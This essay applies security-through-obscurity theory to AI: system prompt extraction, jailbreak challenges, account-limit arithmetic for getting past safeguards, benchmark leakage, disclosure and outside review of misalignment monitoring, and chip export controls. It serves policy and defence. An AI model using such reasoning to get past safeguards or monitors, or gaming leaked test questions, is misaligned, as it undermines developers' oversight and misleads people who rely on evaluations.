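### Pits and cameras

Soldiers hide their defences, but many computer specialists insist that there is no security through obscurity. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) argued that each group could be right about its own problems. He gave the example of a pit hidden under leaves on the path to a house. A trespasser may fall in the first time, but one who jumps clear will avoid the pit on the way back and can tell others where it is.

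Suppose a hidden pit catches 80% of the trespassers who don't know about it and none of those who do. If 100 trespassers come one at a time and never talk to each other, the pit stops about 80 of them. If the first one discovers it and warns the rest, it stops one at most. The owner can restore the protection by filling in the pit between visits and digging another elsewhere. The location then works like a cryptographic key, because the owner can change it and make old warnings useless.

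A hidden camera can stay useful for a long time because an intruder can walk past it many times without learning that it is there. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post on Swire's later work, highlights a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. L is low for surveillance, so secrecy helps the defender a great deal.

Hiding how software works usually adds little protection, because attackers can easily probe a firewall again and again, or buy a popular program and attack their own copy. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, objected to Swire on a security mailing list that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on someone else's computer if the attacker has no continuous access to it.

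Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can test its safeguards millions of times in private. But a customer of a hosted model has to send every attempt to the company that runs it, which can count the attempts and close the account.

### Who gains more from disclosure?

In a 2004 article Swire also considered what disclosure does for defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the result as four cases:

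| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army can tell its own units about a weakness in private and order them to deal with it, so publishing the weakness would mainly help the enemy. The maker of a popular program doesn't know all its users and can't order them to do anything, so a public warning may be the only way to reach the defenders, even though it also reaches attackers. Banks that have spotted a new kind of fraud are an example of the "information sharing" case. Other banks need the details, but the same details would help anyone who wanted to copy the fraud, so the banks tell each other and keep it out of the newspapers.

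According to Swire, open-source advocates assume that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design and spreads good defences to other people. Secrecy is more useful than they expect wherever one of those assumptions fails.

*Security by Obscurity*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), objects that this slightly misses the point. Everyone keeps secrets, and Kerckhoffs's principle is about which ones to rely on. Cryptographers can choose a random key, but a navy sending a troopship across an ocean can't encrypt the ship, so it has to hide the route. This fairly describes why soldiers keep secrets that cryptographers would avoid. But a route is easier to keep secret than most designs, because it matters for only a few days and the next ship can take a different one.

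### Anderson's equivalence result

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed in 2002 that, under the usual assumptions about software testing, publishing a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* starts from the fact that testers find the easy bugs first. If bug *i* turns up at an average rate of E_i per hour of testing, it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−E_i t). In a large program with many bugs of different rarity, the combined failure rate after *t* hours is about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was initially. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours fails about once in 10,000 hours.

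Now suppose the developer hides the code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. With λ = 5:

1. The testers' 10,000 hours accomplish only as much as 2,000 hours with the code would have done.
2. An attacker who could read the code would therefore find a flaw in about 2,000 hours.
3. The attacker can't read it either, and so needs five times as long, which is 10,000 hours.

In symbols, the failure rate is (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), and λ cancels out.

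This argument depends on the code being hidden from testers as well as attackers, but a company's own staff can read it. Anderson answered that outsiders soon do most of the testing. Before release, a large commercial product might have dozens of testers inside the company and tens of thousands outside it.

The same formula shows when that answer fails. If insiders test for *a* hours with the code and outsiders for *b* hours without it, an attacker without the code needs about (λa + b)/K hours to find a flaw, compared with (a + b)/K if everyone has the code. With λ = 5, 50 insiders and 20,000 outsiders who all work the same hours, secrecy lengthens the attacker's search by only 1%. With 1,000 insiders and 100 outsiders, the search takes 4.6 times as long. To get the same protection by publishing, the owner would have to attract about 4,000 more outside testers, all as diligent as the staff.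 Few organisations, apart perhaps from the NSA, have 1,000 capable testers of their own.

Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists what the result assumes. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and alike in their distribution, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as someone finds it. In practice:

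- **Developers are slow.** One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a manufacturer nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and its departments spent the whole time arguing about which of them was to blame.
- **Bugs are related.** For about 20 years, hardly anyone outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more.
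- **Attackers don't search at random.** They concentrate on new code, where most bugs are. Some are also unusually motivated. When Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally put great effort into breaking the encryption.

Hiding the code should help when a program has many bugs that each appear very rarely. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000, or 0.1% of the total, and will almost certainly have missed the one the attacker uses. Hiding the code slows the attacker by the full factor of λ, and the defender loses little because testing was removing so few of the bugs anyway.

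Anderson compared the equivalence of open and closed systems to a theorem in economics, which holds that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. But governments that sold mobile-phone licences under slightly different rules raised very different sums. The theorem was useful because it drew attention to the conditions that had failed, and Anderson hoped the equivalence result would do the same for security.

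### Security as a game of poker

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) questions Kerckhoffs's principle. A poker player's cards are secret, but an experienced opponent may know the player's habits, such as a taste for risk. Game theorists call these habits the player's type. A game has imperfect information if players know each other's types but not each other's cards, and incomplete information if they don't know the types either. In a cipher, the key corresponds to the cards and the design to the type, which Kerckhoffs's principle assumes the enemy knows. Pavlovic argues that defenders can improve their odds by studying the attacker's type and obscuring their own.

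Pavlovic illustrates this with a game in which two players with equal forces push at each other's borders. A defender who holds a compact, round fortress notices each attack only when it arrives, while the attacker surrounding it can see where the defence is weakest. But a defender who gives up a little ground can draw the attacker in, see the next moves coming and eventually surround the attacker. Security researchers do something similar with honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do.

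The game supports watching attackers more than it supports hiding a design. The defender wins because the attacker becomes visible, like an intruder in front of Swire's camera. Pavlovic calls the game a toy model and acknowledges that its attacker takes every bait, unlike a real one.

Pavlovic also concedes that reverse engineering is usually easy, so a program that attackers can run won't stay secret. He proposes another kind of obscurity, in which everyone can read the system's code but an attack is very hard to think of. An attacker might need an idea that no mathematician has had, even if the attack would run in seconds once someone had written it. This might delay attackers for years, but the owner couldn't calculate the delay the way they could calculate how long it takes to try every possible key.

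### What goes unfound when outsiders can't look

Hall and colleagues, like Bellovin, accept that keeping the details of a well-built system private can make it harder to attack. But they object that, over time, the owners start to rely on the secrecy, and nobody outside can tell them about their mistakes. Bellovin and Bush similarly argued in 2002 that when specialists keep a flaw to themselves, other people can't look for a solution, and criminals may know about the flaw long before most defenders do.

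Organisations can learn a lot from outside attacks, as the history of anonymised data shows. Around 2000, organisations were publishing sensitive records after removing people's names. Some specialists had already warned that this wasn't enough, but Hall and colleagues recount that practice changed only after researchers identified real people in data such as Netflix viewing histories. Nobody could take back the data, and publishing it had harmed the people in it. But the attacks protected others whose records organisations would otherwise have published later.

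Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model the argument mathematically. In their model, honest researchers and criminals choose which system to search for flaws, and whoever finds a flaw first either reports or exploits it. Anyone can examine an open system for free, but examining a closed one takes time or money.

Suppose the open system is free to examine and the closed one costs $10,000. A hunter can examine the open system alongside an equally skilled rival, with an even chance of finding its flaw first, or pay to examine the closed one alone and be sure of finding its flaw. An honest researcher who would earn a $5,000 reward for either flaw expects to make $2,500 from the open system and lose $5,000 on the closed one. A criminal who could sell either flaw for $100,000 expects to make $50,000 from the open system and $90,000 from the closed one. Secrecy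 therefore deters the researcher, and only the criminal examines the closed system. Park and Park prove that with enough hunters, and some assumptions about their rewards, criminals are more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one.

The simplest version of the model has an exception when examining the closed system costs more than half of what a criminal could earn from it, because the criminal may then not bother. An owner can therefore gain from secrecy by making the system very expensive to study or by keeping little in it worth stealing. The model also leaves out the owner's testers, who can study a closed system at no extra cost. An owner with many good testers may do better than Park and Park predict, for the same reason as in Anderson's formula.

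AI companies have strong internal teams, but they also restrict outsiders in a way that fits the model badly. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws. A criminal can ignore those terms, but a researcher with a university post and a reputation has to take them seriously, so they mainly deter the people who would have reported what they found.

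### Instructions in every conversation

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before each conversation with a model. It might give the model a name, specify how to format answers and list subjects to avoid. Companies often try to hide these prompts, and often fail. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, a student obtained its instructions within days, including its internal code name, Sydney, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine.

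A system prompt does badly on each of Swire's tests. Anyone with an account can try to extract it, every answer gives some hint of its instructions, and the people who succeed post the text online. A company can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, but the new version also has to be present in every conversation, where the same people can try to extract it.

A company should therefore write the prompt as if customers will read it, and keep passwords and private data out of it. If a customer shouldn't see certain records, the software that stores them should block that customer's access, because telling the model not to reveal them isn't enough. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024. Rivals may learn something from them about how to phrase instructions, but nobody's security depends on keeping them secret.

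### Safeguards against misuse

Developers use several layers of protection to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. They train the model to refuse, run separate programs that check questions and answers, and look for suspicious patterns across accounts. This general design is hard to hide because many employees build it, other companies use similar methods, and customers see some of its effects. Developers should therefore assume that attackers know the design when testing it, and give their testers the same knowledge.

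In February 2025, Anthropic publicly described one such system and invited people to try to defeat it. Over about a week, more than 300 participants held over 300,000 conversations with the protected model, and four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge. A company that had kept the design secret and tested it only on staff might have believed that nobody could defeat it.

A company can publish that it looks for suspicious accounts without revealing which signals it uses or how many it needs before it acts. Those settings are like Swire's camera in that few people have to know them, they are easy to change, and an attacker whose account is closed a week later can't easily tell what led to the closure. An attacker learns much more from an immediate refusal, but an honest customer also needs that refusal to understand what went wrong and rephrase the question.

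Limiting the number of attempts can help even if attackers know about the limit. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard. A person who runs the model privately can expect to succeed after about 10,000 attempts, which a program could make automatically. If a hosted service closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, each account has only about a 0.2% chance of success, and an attacker needs about 500 accounts on average. Getting that many accounts is hard for one person, but much easier for anyone with a network of accounts like the distillers'. Once one attacker succeeds, others can copy the method.

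A company can keep its settings secret and still say clearly what its safeguards are for. Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers borrow the threat model from computer security. A threat model describes which attacks a system should stop, under what conditions, and which attacks it doesn't attempt to stop. The researchers have seen less work in AI on describing those exclusions. A hospital or government needs this information to decide where not to use a model, and publishing it gives attackers little that they couldn't discover themselves.

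### Test questions as keys

Hall and colleagues think some features of AI have no good parallel in computer security. The first is training data. A cipher's design is separate from the messages it protects, so its owner can publish the design without revealing the messages. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, which may include private or copyrighted material, so outsiders can't fully examine the design without seeing data the developer may have no right to show them. It is also unclear whom a researcher should tell after finding that a model repeats private text, because the developer, the owner of the text and the person it describes may all want different things.

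Another difficulty is that a developer who knows exactly how others will judge its model can train the model to do well on the measure without making it better at anything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Hall and colleagues know of no equivalent in security, where revealing how a system works doesn't in itself make it worse at its job.

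Test questions resemble cryptographic keys, because both stop being useful once others know them. Schools publish the syllabus for an examination but keep the paper secret until the day. An organisation that tests AI models can likewise publish the subjects, the scoring rules and some sample questions, and hold back the questions it will use.

Leaked test questions can raise a model's score a lot. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in a 500-question test without having seen them before. If 100 of the questions leak into its training data and it memorises their answers, its expected score rises to 68%, although it has learned nothing useful. A rival model that could answer 68% of the questions without having seen them would have the same expected score.

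Held-out questions are among the secrets in AI that most resemble a cryptographic key, because a few people can write and store them, and can write new ones after a leak. But they are harder to replace than a key. Experts may need days to write one hard question, and scores on a new set aren't strictly comparable with scores on the old one.

Testing a hosted model also exposes the questions, because testers have to send them to computers that the developer controls and trust the developer not to keep them. Conflicts of interest make this worse. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which created the test, said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. Epoch also kept a further set that OpenAI hadn't seen. The kind of protected hardware that guards weights could in principle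 run a test without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the testers.

When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the official answers are right. Testers can reduce this problem by letting independent experts see the full set and by publishing old questions once they have replaced them.

### A flaw that nobody has fixed yet

There is a better case for keeping an unpatched flaw secret than for keeping a design secret, but only for a short time. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in its programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's source code is public, so only the location of the flaws had to be kept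 secret, until website owners could install a fix.

Word leaked slightly early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

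A flaw is hard to keep secret because other people can discover it, and AI makes the search faster. Releasing a fix also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Most security researchers therefore follow what Hall and colleagues call coordinated disclosure. They tell the developer privately, set a deadline for the repair, and then publish. They set the deadline because some manufacturers delay, like the one that spent nine months arguing.

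Eric Rescorla, a security researcher whom Anderson cites, raised a more basic objection. If a program has so many unrelated flaws that removing one hardly helps, publishing that flaw could do more harm than good. People who install the fix are only slightly safer, while those who don't become easy targets. This is a serious argument about programs like Anderson's, which has a million rare bugs. The argument gets weaker if AI systems let defenders find a large share of the flaws, but Park and Park point out that developers already struggle to repair flaws as fast as AI tools find them. They suggest that this could discourage honest researchers from reporting flaws and make criminals more likely to get to the flaws first.

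The same approach suits a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. The finder can tell the developer, who can fix a hosted model for every customer at once. The finder can then describe the problem in general terms. A developer that has released its weights can't make such a fix because it doesn't control other people's copies. Some dangers have no quick fix. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI disclosure rules should be modeled on those in biosecurity rather than computer security, because weaknesses in both AI and biosecurity are hard to fix. If information that would help someone make a biological weapon were withheld until there was a fix, its publication could be delayed indefinitely.

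### Who gets to check the companies?

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

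Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving them out, since an example of a monitoring failure could help someone cause another. But a reader who had only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

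Private access for an outside reviewer is a reasonable compromise, and it corrected that impression here. Swire called this arrangement information sharing, in which defenders learn the details and the public doesn't. But other researchers still can't examine the examples to check whether METR read them correctly. The reviewer also depends on the company being willing to show it unflattering examples and on employees feeling free to talk.

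OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that month put the last of these in doubt. On 9 October it announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

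The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company that lets staff talk to outside evaluators needs rules about what they may share, because those conversations can reveal methods or unfixed flaws as well as risks. But if the company alone interprets the rules, cautious employees will tell an evaluator less than they are allowed to, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. Companies and evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, what information staff may share and who settles disagreements.

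## If methods spread, what still limits who can build a frontier model?

Chips, money and skilled engineers still limit who can build a frontier model after its methods have spread. Kerckhoffs argued that an army should have to keep only the key secret, not the whole cipher system. Someone who controls a scarce physical resource can limit rivals without keeping even a key secret, because rivals who know exactly how to use the resource still have to obtain it. Governments have controlled fissile material since the 1940s to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

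### A bomb design from the library

On 12 August 1945, three days after bombing Nagasaki, the United States published the Smyth Report. In it, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth explained the general science behind the atomic bomb and how the wartime project had organised its work, but not how to build one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted it published partly to show his scientists that they could discuss what was in it and nothing more.

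Two decades later, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested how far a newcomer could get using published science. Its Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to get the bomb, began in 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. They had to design a credible weapon without any classified information. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, they could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expressions would give anything away.

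The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three, much of it part-time. The resulting design was detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, told one of the physicists, David Dobson, that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

The design cost little compared with the nuclear material, which an appendix to the physicists' report identified as the major expense. The plants to make the material would cost about $60 million, or roughly $600 million in 2026 prices, and would need several hundred people to run them.

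Governments have therefore concentrated on controlling the nuclear material. Most countries have agreed to let international inspectors measure their stocks and check them against the records. Stealing metal reduces the stock that inspectors measure, whereas copying a blueprint leaves the original in place. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but in 2026 there are nine. Treaties and alliances also discouraged countries from building weapons, so control of the material doesn't fully explain the lower number.

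### How much did "the secret" matter?

*Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy, questions whether the bomb ever had a single secret that someone could steal. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its budget on the factories that made the nuclear material, and only about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapons.

Frank made a similar point when he introduced the experiment to officials. After the war, many people believed a spy could pass along the secret of the bomb on a few sheets of paper. Frank accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. Sociologists call this kind of understanding tacit knowledge. People learn it through practice and by working beside experts, and much of it is never written down.

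The Soviet Union, which had a spy at Los Alamos and a large industrial programme, tested its first bomb in 1949. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that it could have done so by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that estimate, the stolen information saved two or three years, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the factories.

Tacit skill also limits what the Nth Country Experiment can prove, because the physicists never had to build their design. Nor were they typical newcomers, since Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and they could use Livermore's computers. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the wartime scientists. OpenAI's competitors gained a similar advantage when they saw from o1 that OpenAI's approach to reasoning worked.

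Control of the material has also depended on some secrets, because a material stays scarce only while few people can make it. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch company, took designs for uranium enrichment equipment to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The US government has never relied on scarcity alone, and its reviewers blacked out most of the experiment's reports before releasing them.

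### Why chips make a weaker barrier

To use a stolen training method, a developer still needs an industrial base, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as compute, data and engineering talent. Brundage adds that methods are valuable only because people run them on computing hardware, which he calls "relatively governable".

Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, although the company is often held up as proof that clever methods can replace compute. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only compute for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and left out earlier research and experiments. Someone who stole the V3 recipe would have avoided DeepSeek's research costs, but would still have needed people who could fix a training run when it went wrong, as well as the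 chips.

Frontier developers need a lot of hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) surveyed more than 500 AI supercomputers. The largest had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the survey and China had 15%. These shares are based on where the machines were, so they don't show who was using them.

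Chips are a weaker barrier than nuclear material in several ways:

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| How much a builder needs | A minimum set by physics | Less each year for the same ability |
| Who has it | Mostly governments, often under inspection | Companies all over the world |
| Use from another country | Impossible | Possible over the internet |
| Useful life | Centuries or more for the main materials | A few years at the frontier |

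The short life of chips helps whoever controls the supply, because a country that smuggles in a large stock has to do it again a few years later or fall behind.

### Counting chips from space

A large data centre is hard to hide, so outsiders can estimate its computing power without help from its owner. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used the heat these could remove to estimate the electrical power available to the computers. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside and how many.

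They found about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type in operation. A 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, so Horinger had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, had about 14 times that capacity.

The estimate is rough, and Cottier and Bye's 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger is also only one site, and two others in China may match or slightly exceed it. But even the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold to all its customers by the end of March 2026 would together equal only about 690,000 H100s, or some 60% of Colossus 2.

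*Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, projects that the Horinger data centre will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. The largest sites are growing faster. Epoch AI found that the record capacity for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues from Colossus 2's present size, the expanded Horinger site will have about 3% of the record holder's capacity in early 2028.

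China struggles to make enough good chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei has been using foreign memory chips that it stockpiled before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough to replace them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much suitable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia (1 ÷ 99). Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would reach only about 11%.

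Much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips is tacit, like the skill that Frank thought a blueprint couldn't convey. China can buy or steal documents about chip manufacturing, but its engineers still have to learn to run the process reliably at scale. They are improving, and although Nvidia has a 73-fold advantage in memory supply in 2026, Epoch AI expects that advantage to shrink a great deal in two years.

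### Renting what you can't import

Chinese companies have made up for some of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, gives an October forecast that this remote access would equal about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger and more than all the 910Cs sold by March.

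In November the United States tried to close this route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, from 19 November anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

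Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because someone might divert the chips to China. Many American-owned operations in those countries are exempt.

The same rule abolished an export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025 as part of a wider regulation, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation. The government has therefore strengthened its control of hardware while dropping an unused control on information.

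Sellers of Nvidia chips reacted quickly, telling smaller cloud companies that they would get no chips if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This condition is stricter than the rule, which sets a threshold and allows for licences. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, The Business Times reported.

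Even if it loses all its overseas computing power, Moonshot expects to keep putting out major releases, but a year or more apart instead of the usual six months, according to the same newspaper's unnamed sources. Z.AI's next flagship, already late, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. These are early forecasts from people with knowledge of the companies, and no one yet knows how many licences BIS will grant.

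Smuggling also weakens physical controls. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, over five times the power capacity of all four of Horinger's AI buildings. In this case, the controllers can at least estimate how much got past them.

### How fast does the barrier fall?

Better methods are estimated to halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. At that rate, the requirement halves 4.5 times in three years and becomes about 23 times smaller (2^4.5 ≈ 22.6). A developer could then match the result of a $1 billion training run for about $44 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

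The rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues, who made the estimate in 2024, gave a range of about 5 to 14 months for each halving, and over three years the difference adds up:

| Compute halves every | Reduction in three years | Cost of repeating a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 147-fold | $6.8 million |
| 8 months | 23-fold | $44 million |
| 14 months | 6-fold | $168 million |

Two papers from November 2025 offer newer evidence. *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines the cost of running models, not training them. After accounting for competition and cheaper chips, it estimates that better methods cut the cost of a given level of performance to about a third each year. If training costs fell at the same rate, the $1 billion run would cost $37 million after three years, close to the middle row.

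Their other paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is less encouraging for developers with little compute. The team tested improvements from 2012 to 2023 on small models and could explain only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had measured. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. A developer who learns the best methods but has few chips may therefore gain much less from them than the table suggests.

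Chinese developers have a strong incentive to find more efficient methods of their own. The Business Times reported that Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If the claim is true, a shortage of chips has not stopped the company from improving its methods and may have encouraged it to do so.

To estimate how long a shortage would hold a rival back, suppose a training run takes all of Colossus 2 for three months, and a rival with the same methods has a site the size of Horinger. The rival would need 14 times as long for the same run, or three and a half years. It could instead wait about two and a half years for better methods to cut the compute required 14-fold, if that requirement keeps halving every eight months, and then train for three months. If it trained for six months, the wait would be a little under two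 years.

DeepSeek's own researchers estimated a much shorter lag in October, of three to six months. The calculation behind the longer figure leaves out rented and smuggled chips, distillation, and training across several sites. It also assumes that American companies devote their entire largest site to one training run, although they need many of their chips to serve customers. The US government is trying to bring the real delay closer to the calculated one through measures against chip rental and distillation.

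Leading developers keep training larger models during the delay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for three years, the latest models would use 125 times as much compute as the $1 billion run that a follower could by then repeat for $44 million. The follower would still be far behind the best models. But some dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, depend on a fixed level of ability, which a follower can reach without catching up.

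### Improvements that need few chips

Some methods need very little compute. Developers apply them to an already trained model, or users apply them when they ask it questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify these methods as candidates for extra protection, because a small team or even one person could use them to make a freely available model more capable.

In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had published and trained it on 1,000 worked problems, with reasoning written by a Google model. The final training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would have cost less than $50 at $7 an hour per chip. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths.

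Tom Davidson and colleagues found in a broader 2023 survey that many such techniques improved a model as much as training it with over five times the compute would have, at least on the tasks they were meant for. Fine-tuning, or further training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

Alibaba had paid for the expensive part of s1, just as the victim of weight theft has paid for the training. Chip controls can delay Alibaba's next model, but they can't withdraw one that people have already downloaded. A thief might need only half a dozen large chips to run a stolen trillion-parameter model, which is far below the threshold in the November rule.

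A shortage of chips still limits how much anyone can do with a model. Brundage notes that most computing hardware runs models instead of training them. If the operators of Horinger obtained the same model as the operators of Colossus 2, they could run only about a fourteenth as many copies. This would seriously handicap a company with hundreds of millions of customers, or a government that wanted a million AI researchers, but it would hardly matter to a criminal who needed one copy.
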